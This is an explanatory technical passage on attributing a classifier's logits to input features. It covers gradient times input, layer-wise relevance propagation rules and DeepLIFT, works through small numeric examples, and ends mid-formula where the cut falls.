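# Attributing a classifier's logits to input features: relevance propagation, gradient times input and class sensitivity

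## What does it mean to divide a class score among input features?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" and "car". Each input is a list of numbers called features. For a photograph, the features are usually the brightness values of the pixels; for a medical record, they might be age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The classifier computes one score per class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. Feature attribution splits one of those scores into parts, one number per feature, so that a person can see where the score came from and rank the features. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are long-established ways to do this for neural networks. Both generalise a calculation that a person can do by hand for a linear classifier.

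### Logits and probabilities

The score for a class, before any conversion to a probability, is that class's logit. A linear classifier has one weight for every pairing of a class with a feature, and the logit of class $c$ is the weighted sum

$$z_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step between them, but it too ends in one logit per class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

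$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that a larger logit always gives a higher probability. The class with the largest logit therefore always has the highest probability.

Take an input with three features, x = (2, 1, 1), and a linear classifier with three classes.

| Class | Weights | Calculation | Logit | Probability |
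|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1, 0) | 6 + 1 + 0 | 7 | 73.1% |
| dog | (3, −1, 1) | 6 − 1 + 1 | 6 | 26.9% |
| car | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 + 0 + 0 | −2 | 0.009% |

Statisticians also use "logit" for the logarithm of the odds, a related but different quantity (*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, 2026). Here the cat logit is 7, while the log-odds of cat are about 1.0.

There are two reasons to explain the logit rather than the probability, even though the probability is the number people care about. The first comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which generated images to score highly for a chosen class. An optimiser can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the scores of the other classes, so the paper used the logit. Optimising the probability instead produced worse images. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues,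 2016) gives the second reason. Suppose that two features can each add 100 to a logit, which then passes through a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. With one feature present, the output rises from 0.5 to about 1, and the feature is credited with 0.5. With both present, the output still rises only to about 1, so each is credited with 0.25. Measured on the logit, each feature's contribution is 100 in both cases.

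The logit has its own drawback, because it is high or low only relative to the other logits for the same input. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Dividing a cat logit of 7 among the features therefore accounts for the 7 but doesn't explain why cat scored higher than dog. For example, a feature with equal weights for every class contributes to every logit but affects no probability. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting each feature's average weight across the classes, which removes such contributions.

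### Local sensitivity and contribution

A feature's local sensitivity is the derivative $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the logit would move if the feature changed slightly. Its contribution is how much of the present logit it supplies. People often confuse the two, but they can rank features in opposite orders.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that predicts the capital two investments will yield in ten years as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But of the predicted $115,000, the first investment supplies $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints this last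 figure as $1,000). Both rankings are correct, since the first compares how much an extra dollar in each investment would add to the prediction, and the second compares how much each investment contributes to the current total.

For images, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the distinction as the difference between asking "what makes this image more/less a car?" and asking "what makes this image a car?". *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) discusses a photograph of a scooter that shows the practical difference. Local sensitivity is high over stretches of empty street because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score, even though the empty street is not evidence for a scooter.

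A large derivative at a pixel is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on that pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) correctly defines a high-gradient pixel as one where a small change would most alter the prediction, but then describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at", which does not follow from the definition.

Local sensitivity is still the right measure for finding out how changing a feature would change the prediction. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) applied it to drug discovery, where chemists start from a promising compound and want to know which modification would improve it. In their two-class setting, the sign of each derivative shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much.

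### Dividing the cat logit

In the linear example the local sensitivities of the cat logit are the weights, 3, 1 and 0, and they would be the same for any input. The contributions are the terms of the sum:

$$7 = 6 + 1 + 0$$

Feature 1 ranks first, feature 2 second and feature 3 last. Feature 3 contributes nothing even though its value is 1, because the cat logit does not depend on it. A feature with a large weight would also contribute nothing if its value were zero.

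In this example, ranking the features by weight happens to give the same order as ranking them by contribution, but the two orders can differ. If feature 1 had the value 0.2, the contributions would be 0.6, 1 and 0, and feature 2 would contribute the most, although every derivative would be unchanged.

This division is the simplest case of an attribution, which assigns one number to each feature for a given model, input and output score. The target class is the class whose logit we are explaining, and it need not be the class the model predicts. An image's attributions, arranged in the same grid as its pixels, form an attribution map. Software usually draws this map as a heatmap, with red for features that raise the target logit and blue for those that lower it.

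The three numbers add up to the logit. In the LRP literature, the share that a feature or hidden unit receives is its relevance, and the requirement that relevances add up to the explained score is conservation. Biases, and the small stabilising constants that prevent division by zero, may absorb part of the score. Montavon and colleagues compare conservation to an electric circuit, where all the current that enters at one end comes out at the others. Conservation puts relevances in the same units as the score, so feature 1 supplies 6 of the 7 points, or 86 percent. Adding up the relevances of a pixel's three colour channels, or of all the pixels inside a box around an object, gives the share for that pixel or box. Squared derivatives, a common measure of local sensitivity, add up to the squared length of the gradient instead of the logit. For the cat logit, that sum is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10.

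Conservation is a weak requirement, though, since giving all 7 points to feature 3 would satisfy it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced LRP, gives a more plausible counterexample, which divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the dog logit the terms are 6, −1 and 1, so this rule divides the score of 6 into 4.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The sum is correct, but feature 2, which lowers the dog logit, now appears as evidence for a dog. Under this rule every feature's share has the same sign as the score, even when the feature's own term has the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues therefore also wanted positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it.

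### The reference input and the bias

If feature 1 dropped from 2 to 0 and the other features stayed the same, the cat logit would fall from 7 to 1, losing the 6 points that feature 1 contributes. This loss is the feature's leave-one-out score, where setting a feature to zero counts as removing it. In a linear model, this score equals the contribution exactly. Multiplying a weight by a feature's value therefore compares the input with a reference input in which every feature is zero.

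With another reference $x'$, the contribution of feature $i$ becomes $w_{ci}(x_i - x'_i)$, and the contributions add up to the difference between the logits at the input and at the reference. If x' = (2, 0, 1), the cat contributions are 0, 1 and 0. Feature 2 now ranks first, and feature 1 contributes nothing because it equals its reference value.

Whether zero is a sensible reference depends on what it represents. When a feature counts how often a word occurs in a document, zero means the word is absent, which is a suitable reference. For pixels, zero often means black, and black can be informative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this among the pitfalls of the zero reference. A zero-valued black pixel receives no attribution under this scheme, however much the classifier depends on its being black. Many image pipelines first subtract the average image,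 as Simonyan and colleagues did, so zero represents the average instead of black.

Most classifiers also add a constant to each logit, the bias $b_c$. If "cat" has a bias of 2, its logit becomes 9, of which the features supply 7. The other 2 points are present even when every feature is zero, so there is no obvious way to divide them among the features. They can be reported as a separate item. Bach and colleagues instead spread the bias evenly across the features in their linear example, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) did the same for a classifier that works on statistical summaries of image patches. Here that gives shares of 6.67, 1.67 and 0.67. The features keep their order because each share rises by the same amount, and the shares again add up to the logit. But feature 3 now has a positive share in a logit that does not depend on it, which seems a large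 drawback to accept just to make the shares add up.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that LRP and related methods fail to give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. For example, if feature 1 contains a signal plus some noise, and feature 2 contains the same noise alone, a good classifier has weights 1 and −1, so that the noise cancels. Feature 2 then receives a contribution whenever there is noise, although by itself it carries no information about the class. This is an error if an explanation should point to the signal in the data, but it is correct if an explanation should describe the sum that the model computed, because the model did subtract feature 2. Here, "contribution" has the narrower meaning of a share of the model's arithmetic.

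### Beyond linear models

A nonlinear model has no fixed weights to multiply by. The obvious substitute is the derivative at the input, and this gives the method known as gradient times input:

$$R_i^c = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, gradient times input gives the same division as above. For other models, it is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if the feature were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the input stays constant all the way to zero, which may not be true.

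For one important family of networks the products still add up exactly. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. If such a network has no biases, then doubling the input doubles the output, and more generally $z_c(tx) = t\,z_c(x)$ for any positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

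$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} = z_c(x)$$

which is conservation. Montavon and colleagues reach the same result through a Taylor expansion. Consider the function max(0, x₁ − x₂) at the input (3, 1). The derivatives are 1 and −1, the products are 3 and −1, and they sum to 2, the function's value. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input is complete, their word for adding up in this way, only when the model is linear. That is too narrow, as this function shows.

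With biases, the equality can fail badly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs whose output is 0.5 when both are zero and 0.1 when both are −1. At (−1, −1) a ReLU is inactive, so both derivatives are zero and gradient times input assigns zero to each feature, even though changing the inputs lowered the output by 0.4. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input, here (0, 0), and assigns a third of the fall to one feature and two thirds to the other.

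A harder problem remains even when the derivatives are well behaved. Let the score be the product of two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), so that the score is 1. Gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. The leave-one-out scores are also 1 and 1, because removing either feature reduces the score to 0. To make the shares add up to the score, one could give each feature one half, because the formula is symmetric in the two features and neither has any effect without the other. But suppose that feature 1 was already present and only feature 2 is new. Then feature 2 added the entire point, and the fair division is 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey obtain both divisions with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight path from a reference to the input. The reference (0, 0) gives one half each, and the reference (1, 0) gives 0 and 1.

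Nothing in the function favours one of these divisions. Each term in a sum belongs to one feature, but the score in a product belongs to the pair, so any way of splitting it adds a convention that the model does not contain. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this point for gradient times input, one LRP rule and several other methods. They consider the requirement that, for every set of features, the attributions add up to the change in the score when the whole set is set to zero. The methods meet this requirement only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case they all agree. Otherwise, one number per feature is not enough to describe how features act together.

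### Where the idea came from

The first methods used derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues explained single predictions from many kinds of classifier by the gradient of the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues applied the approach to a deep image network with 1,000 classes. They ranked pixels by the magnitude of the derivative of the class score, which takes one backward pass to compute, and called the result a saliency map. They justified this by starting from a linear model, in which they said the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel, so the pixel's own value does not affect its importance.

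In 2015, Bach and colleagues objected that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there, so a gradient cannot explain why a class score is as high as it is. They proposed dividing the score itself among the pixels by propagating it backward from the output, layer by layer. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and co-workers with an earlier propagation scheme for hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues supplied a general framework, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose central constraint is conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. They stated that this constraint does not determine a unique answer, and they defined LRP as a set of conditions that many different rules can meet. A year later, Shrikumar and colleagues described gradient times input, initially as a simple way to get cleaner images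 than saliency maps give.

All of these methods start from one chosen output. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, removes the softmax and starts from the score of a single class. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the redistribution as a separate calculation for each possible target class. Each class has its own logit, so each has its own division. Feature 2 adds a point to the cat logit and takes one from the dog logit, so an attribution that is right for "cat" has to change when the target class becomes "dog". Class sensitivity is the degree to which an attribution changes with the target class as the model's evidence requires. A linear classifier has it automatically, because each class has its own weights. In a typical deep network the classes share every layer except the last, so one has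 to test whether a propagation rule keeps the classes' attributions distinct on the way back to the input.

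## How do the rules carry a class score back to the input?

In a linear classifier, each term of the logit belongs to one feature, so dividing the logit among the features takes one step. In a deep network, the logit is a sum over hidden units, and each hidden unit depends on a sum over the layer below. LRP first divides the logit among the units of the last hidden layer, as if they were the features of a linear classifier. It then treats each unit's share as a new score, divides that among the units one layer down, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

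### One pass forward and one pass back

The calculation starts with an ordinary prediction, during which the program stores the activation of every unit. Let $a_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in one layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to unit $k$ in the layer above. Before its nonlinear step, unit $k$ receives the sum

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

The user then picks a target class. Its output unit gets a starting relevance equal to its logit, and every other output unit gets zero. If the network misclassified an image, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting from the correct label instead (*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*).

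From there each unit $k$ passes its relevance down in portions, which Bach and colleagues call messages. The relevance of a lower unit is the sum of the messages it receives:

$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

If the messages leaving each unit add up to that unit's relevance, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation. The rules differ only in how they set the size of the messages.

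In all the rules below, the fraction of $R_k$ that unit $k$ sends to unit $j$ depends on activations and weights but not on $R_k$. Doubling the starting relevance therefore doubles every number in the attribution map without changing their ranking, and reversing its sign reverses the sign of every number.

### The basic rule on a network with two inputs

The basic rule (LRP-0) sends relevance down in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to the sum:

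$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

A unit gets a large share if it was active and had a large weight. If both the numerator and the denominator are zero, the share counts as zero.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$z_A = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad z_B = -h_1 + 2h_2$$

At the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hidden activations are 1 and 2, logit A is 4 and logit B is 3. To explain class A, we start with a relevance of 4 at A and 0 at B. The two terms of logit A are 2 × 1 and 1 × 2, so each hidden unit receives a relevance of 2.

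The rule then divides the relevance of each hidden unit between the inputs. The sum at h₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, so x₁ receives 2/1 of h₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1/1, which gives 4 and −2. The sum at h₂ is 1 + 1 = 2, so each input receives half of h₂'s relevance, which gives 1 and 1. Adding the messages gives 5 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and their total of 4 equals the total relevance of the hidden units.

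The second number is negative because input x₂ counts against class A on balance. It raises h₂ and lowers h₁ by the same amount, but h₁ has twice the weight of h₂ in A's logit.

### Counting only the positive contributions

The positive-only rule (z+) ignores every contribution that lowered the sum. Let $p_{jk} = (a_j w_{jk})^+$, where $(u)^+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit then divides its relevance in proportion to these values:

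$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{p_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} p_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The hidden units again receive 2 each, since both contributed positively to A. But h₁ now passes all its relevance to x₁, because x₂ lowered h₁'s activation. x₁ therefore receives 3 and x₂ receives 1. These also sum to 4, but x₂ now counts as evidence for A instead of against it.

The rule can also be described as a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes this about Excitation Backprop, a separately developed method that amounts to the same rule. A walker starts at A and steps to h₁ or h₂ with equal probability. From h₁ it always goes to x₁, and from h₂ it goes to either input with equal probability. It ends at x₁ three times out of four, so x₁ receives three quarters of A's score of 4, which is 3. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the rule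 cannot show evidence against a class whose logit is positive.

Setting x₂ to zero raises logit A from 4 to 5, so its leave-one-out score is −1, which agrees with the basic rule. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the logit from 4 to 1, so its score is 3, which agrees with the positive-only rule. The basic rule's score of 5 for x₁ is too high because h₁ switches off once x₁ falls below one half, and the logit then falls more slowly. The positive-only rule's match on x₁ is a coincidence of these weights, but it gets the sign of x₂'s score wrong because it discards the only contribution that could have made that score negative.

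### Weighting positive and negative contributions separately

The alpha-beta rule keeps both kinds of contribution but normalises each kind on its own:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{p_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} p_{j'k}} - \beta\,\frac{n_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} n_{j'k}}\right) R_k$$

Here $n_{jk} = (a_j w_{jk})^-$ is the negative part of the contribution, so neither fraction is negative. The parameters satisfy α − β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. The sign convention for β varies between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus and required α + β = 1, so the setting that later papers call α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in their notation.

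Bach and colleagues introduced the αβ rule to avoid very large messages without losing relevance. It also lets the user choose how much weight negative evidence gets. In 2016, Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp heatmaps across many networks.

They also wrote that α − β = 1 enforces conservation, but this holds only if each unit has contributions of both signs. In the small network, both contributions to A are positive, so with α = 2 the starting relevance of 4 becomes 8, with no negative share to offset the increase. The same thing happens at h₂, and the final relevances are 12 and 0. In a large network, most hidden units have contributions of both signs, but an average-pooling layer, which replaces a patch of activations by their mean, has only positive weights and needs a different rule.

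The basic rule is an alpha-beta rule in which each unit has its own parameters. At h₁ the positive contributions are twice the net sum and the negative ones equal it in magnitude, so α = 2 and β = 1. At h₂ no contributions are negative, so α = 1 and β = 0. The basic rule therefore gives more weight to negative evidence where the contributions nearly cancel, while the alpha-beta rule applies the same ratio at every unit.

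### Stabilising the division

When the positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero and the basic rule divides by a very small number. The epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_k$ so that it always moves away from zero:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

The constant ε absorbs some relevance. It absorbs a larger fraction at units whose net sum is small, so the weak or contradictory parts of the network contribute less to the map. With ε = 1 in the small network, h₁ passes on half of its relevance and h₂ passes on two thirds. The inputs receive 2.13 and −0.27, which add up to less than half of the logit.

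Whether a given ε is large depends on the size of the sums it is added to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used 0.001, which does little more than prevent division by zero. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) chose 100 for an older type of image classifier by looking at the resulting maps. At that value, the rule acts as a strong filter.

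Small denominators cause trouble only when a unit's relevance does not shrink along with its sum. This can happen with sigmoid units, whose output is one half when the input is zero. For ReLU and tanh units, Ancona and colleagues observe that the ratio of output to input stays bounded as the input approaches zero. If the basic rule applies throughout a network of such units, a unit with a tiny sum also has a tiny relevance, and the division gives a number of ordinary size.

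### Favouring positive contributions by degrees

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. It increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias as a unit whose activation is always 1. The γ rule equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. Samek, Arras and colleagues credit the γ rule to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019).

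Raising γ shrinks the large opposing messages from a unit whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. At h₁ in the small network, the basic rule turns a relevance of 2 into messages of 4 and −2. With γ = 1, the messages are 2.67 and −0.67. The total relevance of x₂ is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), so x₂ appears as evidence against A when γ is below 0.5 and as evidence for A when γ is above 0.5.

The table gives the relevances for class A under each rule, with the leave-one-out scores for comparison.

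| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.13 | −0.27 | 1.87 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.33 | −0.33 | 4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out score | 3 | −1 | 2 |

All six rules rank x₁ first, but they differ on x₂. A user would most need help with x₂, because the large positive weights on x₁ already suggest that x₁ supports A.

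This form of the gamma rule assumes that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. Some newer activation functions also produce negative values, and *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) generalises the rule to them. If a unit's sum is positive, the generalised rule strengthens the positive contributions (activation times weight), including those where both factors are negative. If the sum is negative, it strengthens the negative contributions.

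### Biases, pooling and gates

The usual treatment gives a unit's bias a share of the relevance, like any other contribution, and does not pass that share back to the inputs. If h₂ had a bias of 1, h₂ would be 3 and logit A would be 5. Under the basic rule, the inputs would still receive 5 and −1, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. With a bias of −1, the logit would be 3, but the inputs' relevances would still sum to 4, which is more than the logit.

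Some statements of the basic rule, such as the one by Sarpong and Commey, leave the bias out of the denominator. The bias's share of the relevance then goes to the inputs in proportion to their contributions. With a bias of 1, the inputs receive 5.5 and −0.5, which sum to the full logit of 5. Both conventions have the same name, so two programs can give different maps for the same network.

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest activation in a small patch, and the usual rule sends all of its relevance to the unit that supplied that maximum. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the rules for linear layers apply. After training, batch normalisation rescales activations by fixed constants, so it is also linear. Samek, Arras and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring layer before propagating relevance.

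Multiplication is harder because the split of relevance between two factors is a matter of convention. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design for sequences such as text, multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it in proportion to the two activations, and splitting it equally. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly did best on standard LSTMs, in simulations and on real text. They justify this by comparing the gate to a connection weight, which receives no relevance of its own. The gate still has an influence, because the relevance arriving at the product already depends on how open the gate was.

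### The last step, from the first layer to the pixels

ReLU activations are never negative, but pixel values often are, especially after preprocessing subtracts the average image. The gamma and positive-only rules can therefore work poorly at the input layer, where three other rules are common.

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to squared weights and ignores the input values. In the small network it gives relevances of 2.6 and 1.4. The flat rule divides relevance equally among all the inputs that feed a unit, so it shows only the region those inputs cover, not which of them mattered.

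The zᴮ rule is for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. If $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values that input $i$ can take, its share of unit $j$'s relevance is proportional to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

This measures how far a pixel lies above its minimum if its weight is positive, and how far it lies below its maximum if its weight is negative. A black pixel (value 0) with a negative weight therefore receives relevance, because a brighter pixel would have lowered the unit's value. The basic rule would give the same pixel no relevance.

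Equal division can also start at a higher layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues applied it from a chosen layer downward to make the map coarser, so that it showed the regions the network used rather than the edges. This works only in convolutional layers, where each unit depends on a small patch of the image. In a fully connected layer, every unit depends on the whole image, so equal division gives a uniform map.

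### Different rules at different depths

A composite scheme assigns different rules to layers at different depths. For image classifiers, Samek, Arras and colleagues consider the basic rule suitable only at the very top, where the function is still simple. Below that, they broadly recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers and the highest convolutional layers, the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers, and the zᴮ rule for the pixels.

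The order reflects a trade-off. The basic rule follows the network's gradient closely, but in a deep network that gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, which makes the map noisy. In the lower layers, it is also hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the class score. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels instead. Deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives the rules from local approximations, gives a more formal argument for the same choices.

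*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used a composite of this kind, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

Both Samek, Arras and colleagues and the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) assign the gamma rule to the lower convolutions. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a rule for the upper layers of deep classifiers, which appears to be a slip. They also report that composites follow the model's behaviour better than any single rule, but this is not true of every network. The CLEVR-XAI study compared single rules with combinations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and Samek, Arras and colleagues report that using the positive-only rule throughout worked best. They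 also note that the epsilon rule alone worked well for a convolutional text classifier.

For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer first, because it has no parameters to set. But the rule ignores negative evidence, and they find its maps not selective enough on typical image classifiers. If a measure of explanation quality is available, they suggest searching over rules and parameters. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates that search with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the parameter settings that score best. The quality of the results is limited by the quality of the measure. As the small network shows, changing one parameter can reverse the sign of a feature's relevance, so the search can affect whether a feature counts for or against the class, as well as how the map looks.

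### When the basic rule is gradient times input

The basic rule gave 5 and −1 for class A. The derivatives of logit A are also 5 and −1, and since both inputs equal 1, gradient times input gives the same values. The two methods agree for every bias-free network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

The proof shows that at every layer

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}$$

At the output this is true because the relevance is $z_c$ and the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds for the units $k$ of some layer. Putting it into the basic rule gives

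$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k}$$

If unit $k$ is active, then $a_k = z_k$ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, then $a_k = 0$, so it sends nothing down, and no derivative passes through it either. What remains is

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j}$$

by the chain rule. A max-pooling unit has the same activation as the unit that won, and its derivative with respect to that unit is 1, so sending all the relevance to the winner preserves the equality too. At the input layer, the activations are the features, and the formula is gradient times input.

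On these networks, the basic rule's result can be computed with one ordinary gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) accordingly classes the rule as a gradient method and separates it from the rules that change the backward pass.

The equality still holds with biases if they keep their own share, as in the example where the inputs still received 5 and −1. It fails if the program leaves the biases out of the denominator, if ε is large enough to be noticeable, or wherever the gamma or alpha-beta rule changes the shares.

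The epsilon rule also stops matching gradient times input with other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues prove that, when ε is small enough to neglect, the rule multiplies the input by a modified gradient in which each unit's slope $f'(z)$ is replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For a tanh unit at z = 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so a saturated unit still passes relevance on, though gradient times input almost ignores it. This difference is reasonable because the ratio for tanh is the average slope between zero and $z$. For a sigmoid unit at z = 0.01, however, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. They found that with sigmoid or softplus units, the attributions were concentrated on a few features and were no longer meaningful.

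Their result changes only the slopes and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not cover the alpha-beta rule, as *Playing the Network Backward* notes. That paper instead describes the alpha-beta family on ReLU networks using signed random routes, which generalise the walk from A to the inputs.

### DeepLIFT and the reference input

All the rules so far measure contributions from zero. DeepLIFT measures them from a chosen reference input, so what it divides is the difference between two logits. The network runs once on the reference, and the program records each unit's activation there, written $\bar a_j$, with $\bar z_k$ for the sums. The starting relevance is $z_c(x) - z_c(\bar x)$. Under the version called the Rescale rule, relevance goes down in proportion to each unit's share of the change:

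$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j - \bar a_j)\,w_{jk}}{z_k - \bar z_k}\,R_k$$

Biases cancel in the differences, so none of the relevance gets lost in them.

If the reference for the small network is (0, 1), only x₁ differs from the actual input. At the reference, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and logit A is 1, which is 3 less than at the actual input. The change in h₁ accounts for 2 of this difference and the change in h₂ for 1. Both changes come from x₁, so x₁ receives 3 and x₂ receives 0. Multiplying the derivative at (1, 1) by the change in x₁ would give 5, because that derivative doesn't reflect that h₁ stays at 0 for part of the way from the reference to the input.

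DeepLIFT can do this because it replaces each unit's slope with a finite difference, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For h₁, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the factor is one half, whereas the gradient would be 1. With an all-zero reference, no biases and units that output zero for a zero input, the finite difference becomes $f(z)/z$. The Rescale rule is then equivalent to the basic rule and again gives 5 and −1.

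DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but unlike the positive-only rule it keeps both. Sixt and colleagues write its rule for linear layers as two linked streams. For lower units whose activation lies above the reference, the positive stream is

$$r_l^{+} = W_+^{\top} r_{l+1}^{+} + W_-^{\top} r_{l+1}^{-}$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term matters when a unit suppresses something that itself counts against the class. Two negatives make a positive, and the suppression appears as evidence for the class. The negative stream has a matching formula, so evidence can cross from one stream to the other at every layer. For the ReLU step, DeepLIFT offers a choice between Rescale and another rule, RevealCancel.

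Ancona and colleagues show that when a network multiplies two ReLU outputs, the Rescale attributions may no longer add up to the difference between the logits. They advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on LSTMs.

### Computing relevance as a modified gradient

Montavon and colleagues break the positive-only rule for one layer into four operations, which also work for the basic rule. The program computes the sums $z$, divides the relevances by them, sends the quotients backward through the weights, and multiplies the results by the activations.

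In the first layer of the small network, the basic rule divides the relevances (2, 2) by the sums (1, 2), which gives the quotients (2, 1). Sending these back through the weights gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1. Both inputs are 1, so multiplying by them leaves 5 and −1. The positive-only rule sets the negative weight to zero, so the sums become (2, 2), the quotients (1, 1) and the result (3, 1).

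Deep-learning libraries already send numbers backward through the weights to compute gradients, so most programs for relevance propagation alter that calculation rather than write a new one. Ancona and colleagues implement the epsilon rule in five lines of code by redefining the gradient of each nonlinear step as its output divided by its input. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise changes only the backward step of the ReLU units. The earlier version of that software handled each architecture separately and had grown to about 4,000 lines.

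The gamma rule needs altered weights as well. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) gives a short function that runs whenever a layer produces its output. It computes a second output $z$ with the strengthened weights and replaces the true output $y$ by

$$z \cdot \left[\frac{y}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

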